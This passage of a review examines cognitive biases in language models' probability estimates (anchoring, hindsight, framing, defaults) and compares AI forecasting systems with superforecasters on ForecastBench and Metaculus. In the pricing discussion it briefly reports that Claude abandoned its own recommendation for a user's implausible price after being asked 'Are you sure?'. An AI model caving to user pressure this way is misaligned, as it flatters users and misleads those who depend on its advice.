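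Models also seem to misjudge the evidence in a description. In 96 questions, the evidence grew stronger step by step, so the probability should have kept moving in one direction. Across five models, it moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons, whereas the same models made conjunction errors in at most 10% of cases. GPT-5.4's estimates also differed by 20.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 25.8, depending on whether one favourable or one unfavourable sentence was added. This result is less worrying because the sentences contained real evidence, such as a student having got several practice questions right, so the shifts may be reasonable.

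### Everyday inferences

Kamath and colleagues compared models with people on ProbCOPA, a set of 210 everyday inferences. Each one pairs a situation, such as an accident on the highway, with a possible effect, such as worse traffic than usual. The researchers took 105 questions from an older test, in which people chose the more plausible of two effects, and split each in two so that people would judge each effect on its own.

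They recruited 328 native English speakers online. Each person rated up to 30 inferences on a slider from 0 ("definitely not the effect") to 100 ("definitely the effect"), after five practice questions with feedback. A guide under the slider matched numbers to words, with 66 to 84 labelled "likely". After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, each inference had ratings from 25 to 30 people.

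Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, answered the same questions 30 times each, with the same guide to the scale. The researchers compared whole sets of answers to see whether a model's 30 answers were spread out like those of 30 people.

People's ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. Models rarely gave answers in the middle, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. When people thought an effect was very likely or very unlikely, the models gave similar ratings. When people's median rating was near the middle, the models usually gave a more extreme one.

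Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain why the models failed to match them. When 30 new people rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.98, including in the middle of the scale. On the same 30 inferences, giving the models more room to reason never changed their median answer by a statistically significant amount. The models did list other possibilities in 90 of the 100 samples of written reasoning that the researchers read. For example, when the question was whether the owner of a bike with a flat tyre pumped up the tyre, the model considered that the owner might have taken the bike to a shop.

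Kamath and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models are overconfident. But overconfidence means that events given a 95% chance happen less than 95% of the time, which can't be checked here because nobody knows how often these effects follow. Alur and colleagues compared forecasts with real outcomes and found the opposite error: the forecasts were too close to 50%. The two results are compatible, because a model that gives a 75% chance to events that happen 90% of the time avoids the middle of the scale but is still too close to 50%.

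Models do give estimates in the middle of the range on some questions. In OptimismBench, between 2% and 30% of answers were exactly 50, depending on the model. Cho and Koshiyama treated these answers as refusals and left them out of the main scores. They chose scenarios where a reasonable estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, whereas many of the ProbCOPA effects are obviously likely or unlikely.

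### Why models vary less than people

A model's 30 answers to a question were almost always closer together than the answers of 25 to 30 people. Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on all 210 inferences. Kamath and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, but several models produced endless strings of nonsense before their answers varied as much as people's. Giving the model a different persona for each answer, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa, helped only a little. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought their spread closer to the human one, but a second group of people matched it more closely.

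Comparing 30 people's estimates with 30 runs of a model is uneven, because the people have had different experiences, while the runs all come from the same training. One person who answered 30 times would probably vary less than 30 people too. A model that gives nearly the same number every time is convenient for someone who wants a single estimate, but its small spread can be mistaken for certainty. If 30 runs all land between 80% and 85%, the model is consistent, but all 30 could be wrong for the same reason.

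The lack of variation in models' answers is a defect for anyone who uses models to stand in for survey respondents. People disagreed most about the inferences with middling ratings, and Kamath and colleagues found no inference that people agreed was of medium likelihood. A median of 50 therefore usually means that people's answers were scattered over much of the scale, not that they shared a belief in even odds. A model that gives 80% every time doesn't reproduce that disagreement.

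### What agreement with people shows

When a model's ratings match people's, it has probably understood the situation as they do and used similar common knowledge. That matters if the model has to predict what people will expect, but it doesn't make the ratings correct. In the medical test problem where 1% of people are ill, the typical person answers 90% and the correct answer is 8.3%. A second group would make the same mistake just as reliably, and a model that matched them perfectly would be wrong by more than 80 points.

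People and models may also interpret the ProbCOPA question differently. In one inference, a girl looked pale and, as a result, her father read her a story. Very few pale girls get a story for that reason, so the probability is low. But some people may rate how well the story fits the situation, which would give a higher number. If so, the models' more extreme answers could be closer to the true frequencies, and the gap between models and people would reflect how each interpreted the question. Jhang, who used the same inferences in a later experiment, treats the human ratings as a description of what people say, not as the right answers.

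Researchers could check some of these inferences against real frequencies. For example, they could use traffic records to find how often an accident on a given highway slows traffic, then compute a Brier score for each group's ratings. No such records exist for the pale girl and her father, and a survey of any size would only measure the average opinion more precisely.

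## The pull of irrelevant numbers, wording and known outcomes

When a question gives no base rate, things that have no bearing on the event can move the estimate. An unrelated number can pull the answer towards it (anchoring). The same facts can lead to different judgements when the wording changes (framing). People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias). Psychologists described these effects decades ago, and researchers have recently rerun many of the experiments on language models.

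### Anchoring

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which they rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

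The anchoring index measures the strength of the pull by dividing the shift in the estimate by the shift in the anchor:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. It is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimate moved as far as the anchor did. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual index for people at 0.4 to 0.6. Researchers and commentators agree less about the effect of numbers that people can see are random. Contributors to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubt that such numbers have much effect.

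Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions for testing models. In 60 of them, the model is first asked whether the answer is higher or lower than an anchor (does Norway have more or fewer than 2,500 fjords?) and then for its own estimate. In the other 40, the question follows an unrelated remark. For example, a question about a pelican's weight follows a remark that a slot machine stopped on 114.

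Eleven models answered each question 100 times with each anchor. The smallest, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, was clearly anchored on 61% of the questions. GPT-4o was anchored on 27%, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, on 25% and 22%. Anchors in unrelated remarks had little effect on the best models. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 5% of the questions with such remarks, compared with 33% of those that asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor.

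The average index on the higher-or-lower questions ran from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, which overlaps with the human range. But Huang and colleagues dropped the minus sign whenever an estimate moved away from the anchor, so random variation raises the index. This probably inflates small models' scores most, because their answers vary more.

### Anchors and what the model already knows

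In a later experiment, Jhang reused 36 of the SynAnchors questions, rejected 24, most of which had no factual answer, and added 24 new ones. Ten questions went into a trial run and 50 into the main test. For every question, the anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. Some prompts presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and others as a figure from a "reliable reference source".

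Jhang calculated the index from logarithms so that it compares ratios, and a question about kilograms counts as much as one about millions of people. Suppose the true answer is 300, so the anchors are 450 and 200. If the model answers 330 after the high anchor and 270 after the low one, its index is ln(330/270)/ln(450/200) = 0.20/0.81, or about 0.25.

The last column of the table shows how often each model answered correctly without an anchor, based on 20 estimates in the trial run.

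| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable source" | Answers already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 15% |

Random numbers hardly moved the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini. Qwen3-8B's index was 0.95, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 2.23, so the experiment can't show that the model was anchored. One pair of wild guesses can distort the average, because a question scores 2.8 if its two answers differ by a factor of ten for any reason. The same model's figure of −0.37 makes no sense as a response to a reliable source, which also suggests noise. The interval for gpt-oss-120b is almost as wide.

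The stronger models may have resisted the random numbers only because they remembered the facts. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models answer classic psychology questions in the roles of real survey respondents. On the question about African countries, Qwen 2.5 Max gave the right number, 54, in 99.95% of cases, and anchors made almost no difference, just as they would have for a person who knew the answer.

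*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares general-knowledge questions with questions about invented quantities, which a model can't answer from memory. On the general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0. On the invented quantities, its index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so it more or less repeated the anchor. People are usually somewhere in between, because anchors move them even when they partly know the answer.

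Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that a model's resistance to anchors follows its confidence rather than its accuracy. A model that is sure of a wrong answer will therefore resist an irrelevant number, but it may also resist a useful correction.

### When a number deserves some weight

Moving towards an anchor is sometimes right. If a person guesses that Norway has 1,000 fjords and then reads 1,500 in a good atlas, they should move most of the way to 1,500. How far they should move depends on how reliable the atlas is and how much they knew before. A number from a random-number generator should get no weight. For an invented quantity, the anchor is the only evidence in the prompt, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* acknowledges that repeating it may therefore be the rational answer.

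The higher-or-lower question is ambiguous for the same reason. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords seems to think 2,500 is plausible. AnchorBench, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues that Jhang cites, therefore separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

In Jhang's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 distinguished well between the random number and the one from a "reliable" source. The random number did not affect their estimates, while the "reliable" one pulled them a little under halfway towards it. This made them less accurate because Jhang had deliberately made the reliable source wrong, and an index of 0.49 puts an estimate about 22% off the truth. Neither number affected Gemini's estimates on its high setting, which is reasonable if it could already answer correctly.

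The numbers that models are given in practical tasks are seldom completely random or completely reliable. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* by Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), models acting as sellers opened price negotiations with an anchor, which influenced the models acting as buyers much as it influences people. An opening price gives some information about what the seller expects, but the seller also has a reason to exaggerate. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), prompts that included an earlier score changed the ratings of seven of the eight models that were grading answers. The prompts also told the models that they were revising a rating, so the changes can't be attributed to the score alone.

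Anchoring in pricing varies by model. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while the other models tested gave the same price every time. Pressure from the user can shift a model's price more than a number alone. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), Claude often dropped its own recommendation and adopted the user's suggested price, even an implausible one, after being asked "Are you sure?" once. ChatGPT revised more cautiously.

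For forecasting systems that search the web, the order of the results may matter more than any single number. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that gave ten models the same documents but varied whether the one supporting the right answer came before or after the one supporting the wrong answer. The order affected nine of the models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, although several models declined to commit to an answer in most trials.

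### Hindsight

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. People who review a past decision about risk usually know the result, so they tend to judge the danger as more obvious than it was.

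Jhang tested models on 90 everyday situations from ProbCOPA, the set that Kamath and colleagues used to compare models with people. Each model first rated the likelihood of a possible effect. In a separate conversation, Jhang told the model that the effect had happened and asked how likely it would have seemed from the situation alone. Some of these prompts included an instruction to set the outcome aside. In a third version, Jhang told the model that the effect had happened and then asked the original question again.

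The first two columns of figures show how many percentage points the ratings moved from the model's own advance ratings. The second of these columns combines two differences that Jhang reports separately.

| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | Not told to | Probability given to an effect it knew had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +1 | 75% |
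| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −3 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | +9 | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +50 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46 | 94% |

When the prompt told the models to set the outcome aside, five of the six set-ups rated the effect as slightly less likely than they had in advance, which is the opposite of hindsight bias in people. Only Qwen3-8B's drop reached Jhang's 5-point minimum. The models might be overcorrecting. Jhang also suggests they may have seen these public questions in training, or that the wording and the noise in the advance ratings may have caused the drop.

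Without that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B raised their ratings by almost 50 points, about twice the shift among Fischhoff's students. They may have answered a different question, whether the effect happened. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini on its high setting seem to have done the reverse. They gave an average of about 75% to effects that the prompt had just said were real, as if asked how well the effect fit the situation. The results show more about how each model interprets the question than about a shared bias, and Jhang did not ask people the same questions.

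Telling a model to forget what it knows is less reliable outside this experiment. Jhang cites a 2026 paper, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, on the limits of asking models to forecast past events as if they didn't know the results. Developers can't rely on such an instruction to test a forecasting system on old questions, so they need questions settled after the model's training data end.

### Wording and defaults

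Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing experiment, from 1981, is about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain one. When the same options were described in terms of deaths (400 people die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies), 22% chose the certain one.

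The three DeepSeek models that Zhang and Ma tested showed no framing effect. They were equally cautious about gains and losses, even though the prompts asked them to answer as particular people who might well show the effect.

Wording can also affect a plain calculation. In one of Jhang's tests, 60% of people are in group A and 40% in group B, and the model has to work out the overall chance of success. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B succeed. The answer is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40, or 46%. Half of the prompts give failure rates instead, here 50% and 60%. The answer is still 46%, but a model that averages the failure rates without subtracting the result from 100 will get 54%.

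Four models without reasoning gave answers that differed by 9.2 points on average between the two wordings. The gap fell to zero when they wrote out the arithmetic, so it seems unlikely to be the same thing as people's reluctance to accept deaths.

People also tend to stay with the option already in place. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions and asked for the probability that one of two options was better for the person. Some prompts labelled that option the current state of affairs, and others labelled it a preselected default. Jhang specified in the prompts that chance had decided which option got the label and that switching cost nothing.

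Neither label changed any set-up's average answer by more than 2 points. But the models' probability that an option was better was 50 to 72 points higher when an independent adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances favoured it than when the adviser favoured the other option. As with the anchors, the models mostly distinguished an arbitrary cue from an informative one. However, Jhang's prompts made the difference obvious, and a real default may be an implicit recommendation.

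### Choosing between gambles

Anchoring, the framing of calculations and hindsight distort beliefs, which researchers can often compare with a right answer. Choices between gambles also depend on preferences. Many people turn down a coin toss unless they stand to win about twice what they could lose, which is called loss aversion. They also give small probabilities too much weight, which leads them to buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In a 1979 study by Kahneman and Tversky, 72% of people preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a certain gain of 5 pounds, and 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

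Neither preference is necessarily an error, because nobody can say how much another person should dislike losing money, but a pair of choices can be inconsistent. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, illustrate this with two more of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. In the first, people receive $1,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a guaranteed $500. Most take the $500. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a guaranteed loss of $500. Most gamble. Yet in both problems the safe option leaves them with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000.

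Bini and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. On the belief questions, larger and newer models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers out of ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On the preference questions, larger and newer models answered less rationally and more like most people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question out of six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

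A forecasting task gave the same result for beliefs. The models saw a series of numbers in which each value depends partly on the one before. If half of any deviation from the average carries over, a value 10 above the average should be followed by one about 5 above the average. People overestimate how much carries over. The smaller models did too, but the larger ones came close to the true rate.

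Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find statistical truths. They haven't tested either idea, and the models they studied date from 2023 and 2024. If the pattern holds, a model could estimate a small risk accurately and then, like a person, recommend paying too much to avoid it.

In some of Zhang and Ma's results, newer models showed less bias than people. When a task rewards always betting on the more likely outcome, only 30% of people do so, but all the models did. Favouring the more likely outcome also makes models bad at drawing random samples, but it is the correct strategy here. People are also reluctant to cause harm by acting, even to prevent a greater harm. In a vaccine scenario that tests this, about 45% of people typically refuse, compared with 0.2% to 9.4% of answers from five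 models.

### What reduces these biases

Written reasoning has worked best, although it doesn't always work. It removed the framing gap in Jhang's arithmetic problems, and the reasoning models were the least anchored in SynAnchors. Huang and colleagues also tried a two-stage prompt, in which the model sets a standard for its answer before giving one. This cut the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Telling the models to think carefully made both slightly more anchored.

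Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found that stronger GPT models were still swayed by an anchor even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore it. Collecting hints from several angles worked better, because no single hint dominated. Some of the anchors were facts and expert opinions, so part of the effect they measured may be a reasonable use of evidence.

Warning a language model against mental shortcuts can make its judgements less accurate. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two open models on judgement problems that included anchoring, sunk costs and base rates, and found that such warnings lowered accuracy by 4.4%. Directly changing the models' internal activity reduced bias by 26 to 32%, but correcting the Qwen model's judgement biases lowered its scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 points. Bini and colleagues found that telling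 models to act as a rational investor modestly improved both their beliefs and their preferences.

Jhang mainly studies asking for several estimates, a method that has worked well with people. A person's second guess, made some time after the first, often adds information, so the average of the two is more accurate than either. When a model gives five estimates in one reply, it produces each one with the earlier ones in view, so they are less independent.

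Using five weighted estimates had mixed effects. It moved Gemini's hindsight shift on the high setting from −4.0 to +0.5, and brought Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of events that had happened about 4 points closer to 100%. It also raised gpt-oss-120b's index for random anchors from 0.04 to 0.20, though that figure is very noisy. Of the 45 tests in Jhang's published plan, only one found an effect clearly larger than the preset minimum, and that effect was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b gave five estimates for an event it knew had happened, its error rose from 7 to 18 points. Any spread in the estimates for a certain event pulls their average below 100%.

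The simplest remedy is to leave the irrelevant number or the known outcome out of the prompt. Users can leave out a random figure or an earlier score, but not a fact the model learned in training.

### The biases compared

The table covers the biases in this section and in the earlier tests. The middle column is for small models and models that answer without reasoning, and the last column is for larger models, mostly from 2025 and 2026. The tests differ in design, so the figures are only a rough guide.

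| Bias | People | Small models or no reasoning | Larger recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | Very common | Errors of 11 to 26 points on story problems | Almost none when they write out their working |
| Conjunction errors | 58.5% of judgements about pairs of states | Common in Qwen3-8B | 18.8% for GPT-5, and small or none on average in Jhang's newer models |
| Denominator neglect | Common among the less numerate | Little evidence | Absent in at least five of Zhang and Ma's six models |
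| Yes-bias | Little sign when the question states both outcomes | Clear in GPT-5.4-mini | Present in GPT-5.4, with a mild lean towards "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Anchoring on an arbitrary number | Index of 0.4 to 0.6, less certain for visibly random numbers | Common in SynAnchors, but noisy | Near zero for known facts, near 1 for invented quantities in gpt-oss-120b |
| Framing | Strong (72% against 22%) | 9-point gap in calculations | No effect in three DeepSeek models |
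| Hindsight | Outcome seems more likely (34% to 57%) | Small reverse shift if told to set the outcome aside, large rise if not | Small reverse shift or none if told to, from −3 to +50 points if not |
| Defaults and current state | Strong | Near zero, but uncertain | Near zero when the prompt says the label is random |
| Inconsistent choices between gambles | Common | Less human-like in the older and smaller models of 2023–24 | More human-like in the largest models of 2023–24 |

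## Accuracy against the best human forecasters

Forecasting accuracy also depends on knowledge, so a model that resists anchors and obeys the rules of probability can still know too little to forecast an election, while one with a strong yes-bias may do well because it knows a lot. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much these traits matter by having models and people forecast real events and comparing their scores. In that time, the models have gone from about the level of guessing to nearly tying the best groups of people.

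### The first contests

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament that attracted 843 participants. The questions covered US politics, technology companies, disease outbreaks and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median forecast of the human crowd. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of answering 50% to every question.

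*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a language-model system that searched for news articles, summarised them, produced several forecasts and combined them. On questions that opened after the models' training data ended, the system had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), against 0.149 for the human crowds on the forecasting platforms. On questions where the crowd's forecast lay between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240, both only slightly better than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would score.

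In the same year, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues compared the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions with the forecasts of 925 people in a tournament. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two crowds. It also reports that the models were biased towards yes, with forecasts averaging about 57% when slightly fewer than half of the events happened. With only 31 questions, one crowd could have been considerably more accurate than the other without the difference reaching significance.

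The people in these contests were mostly ordinary forecasters. Karger and colleagues set a higher standard in the first round of ForecastBench, in July 2024, by recruiting 39 superforecasters. On the same 200 questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 (lower is better), the median forecast of a group from the general public scored 0.121, and the best model scored 0.122. The superforecasters' lead over the model was far too large to be due to chance.

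### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks a program assembles 500 new questions. Half are "dataset questions", which it makes by filling templates with figures from public databases of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia entries. The other half are "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give examples from September 2025. One dataset question asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the previous year. One market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

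Ten days before forecasts are due, the program records the value of each series and the market price. Entrants then submit one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date. The program checks for new outcomes and updates the scores every night. It gives the average dataset score and the average market score equal weight, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

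There are three leaderboards. The Baseline board is for models run with a standard prompt and no tools. The Tournament board allows any aid, such as searching the web or combining several models, and is the one the institute uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters. A system has to wait 50 days before it appears on either of these boards, because earlier scores are too unstable. In the meantime, a preliminary board ranks it on dataset questions alone.

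The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and today's systems answer different ones. A raw Brier score would favour whoever had the easier set, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On the Tournament board, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 market questions and the market price scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.

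Dataset questions have no market price, so the program estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them. The method depends on models that took part in more than one round. Suppose an older model scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on the same questions in 2024, then 0.01 worse than a new model on a shared set of questions in 2025. The new model is then an estimated 0.02 behind the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question.

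That estimate is only right if the older model forecast as well in 2025 as in 2024. It had probably got worse as its knowledge went out of date, which would make the 2025 questions look harder than they were and the new model look better than it was. When estimating question difficulty, ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models that are more than a year past the end of their training data.

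### From a clear gap to a statistical tie

In October 2025 the best model on the Tournament board was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101. The superforecasters scored 0.081, and GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the superforecasters would get 68 and GPT-4.5 about 60.

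The gap of 0.020 was an estimate. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends entirely on the models that link them. GPT-4.5 had also seen the market prices and mostly repeated them.

The best scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extended this trend and projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They were responding to a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who had predicted that it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had predicted one or two.

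In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

"Statistically indistinguishable" refers to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sides were equally accurate. The institute estimated it by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws new sets of questions at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and rescores the forecasters on each set. This shows how much the gap depends on which questions were asked. Researchers conventionally take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

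Against the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If DeepMind's system were as good as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least this much by chance about one time in seven. That is too often to conclude that it is worse, but it is weak grounds for calling it equal. The case for calling Cassi's system equal is better, because chance would produce a gap at least as large as its own about two times in five.

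The highest-ranked system was also probably a little lucky. Dominus counted 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions to analyse, and the best of hundreds of results tends to overstate the ability of the system that produced it. The institute does not claim that any system has overtaken the superforecasters overall. It cautions that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the scores will shift as more questions resolve, and that the link to the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time".

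Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by the autumn the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, and the best AI system scored 68.8. The public's forecasts scored 62.8, and models without special tuning scored a little over 61. A forecaster who put 68.9% on the right answer every time would also score 68.9, so the best people and the best systems are both closer to the score for always answering 50%, which is 50, than to a perfect 100. Some of the remaining gap can't be closed, because many events depend partly on chance.

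These four figures come from one leaderboard at one time and are not comparable with figures from an earlier date, because the index changes even when a forecaster does nothing. To turn adjusted market scores back into something like an ordinary Brier score, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the market questions that have resolved so far. In August 2026 that average was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, or 75.6 on the index. In April the average was lower, and the same forecasts had earned 80.3. The superforecasters had not made a forecast since July 2024, so the drop does not show that they were getting worse.

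### The objection to the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied in *Not So Fast* a week after the July announcement. It objected that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. It added that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally depend on discussion and updating.

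The strongest part of this objection is the age of the baseline, which the institute concedes. The comparison between the superforecasters and the newest systems relies on a chain of estimates that grows with each new round of questions. The published scores don't show whether those estimates have favoured one side.

The superforecasters discussed each other's forecasts, so the baseline includes some of the benefit of a group. It probably still understates what superforecasters can do, because it doesn't include what a standing team gains from working together for months, as the Good Judgment Project's teams did.

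ForecastBench scores forecasts that people and AI systems make on a single date, so it compares how well each side judges a question at a given moment. It doesn't measure how well either side revises its forecasts as the news changes, though a client who pays for a forecast over six months also benefits from those revisions. AI systems can revise their forecasts too, and much more cheaply than a team of people can.

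Many superforecasters had expected AI to beat their score on the benchmark early, but doubted that this would mean much. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that it would happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the superforecasters' reasons for doubt. They pointed to the old baseline and to the many systems that developers enter every two weeks, one of which would eventually beat the score by luck. They also said that many of the questions are about subjects with plenty of data, where models have an advantage.

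The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. It was still gathering the human forecasts when Harford wrote in October. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published in late November, still relied on the July announcement for its claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The new round should replace the estimated link with a direct comparison on the same questions.

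Good Judgment expects the new round to help only temporarily, because the human forecasts will immediately start to go out of date again. It would prefer a continuous public competition that allows updates and uses questions chosen by people who have real decisions to make. However it is designed, a new baseline will also differ from the old one because the best human forecasters now use AI for research, so a superforecaster's score in 2026 will partly reflect those tools.

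### Ten Pros against ten bots

In Metaculus' FutureEval, Pro forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same months, so the human baseline doesn't go out of date. In July, Good Judgment cited it as evidence that people were still ahead, since the Pros had won by a large margin in every season published by then. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the margin had almost disappeared in the spring season.

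The spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros forecast on 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so that the bots could not copy them. The ten bots that did best on the other questions formed the bot team. Because the team was chosen and tested on different questions, no bot could earn a place through luck on the test questions, as it could if the team were simply taken from the top of a leaderboard.

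For each team, Metaculus combined the ten forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then compared the teams with a "head-to-head" score, which for a yes-or-no question is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 80% and the Pros gave it 90%, the score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about −11.8. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 66% instead of 80%.

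| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6 |

Each season has its own questions, Pros and bots, so small changes from one row to the next mean little. Metaculus saw no clear trend during the first four seasons, and the intervals are wide enough that the bots could have been about 15 points behind throughout. Metaculus reports that the Pros' clearest win was in the second quarter of 2025, with a p-value of 0.00001. The jump to −1.25 is far too large to be noise, since the spring interval is entirely above the one for the second quarter of 2025.

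In the spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the average difference in score was close to zero. Metaculus warns against reading this as a tie. The interval includes zero, but it also includes −4.9, and a real gap of that size would matter to anyone choosing between the two teams.

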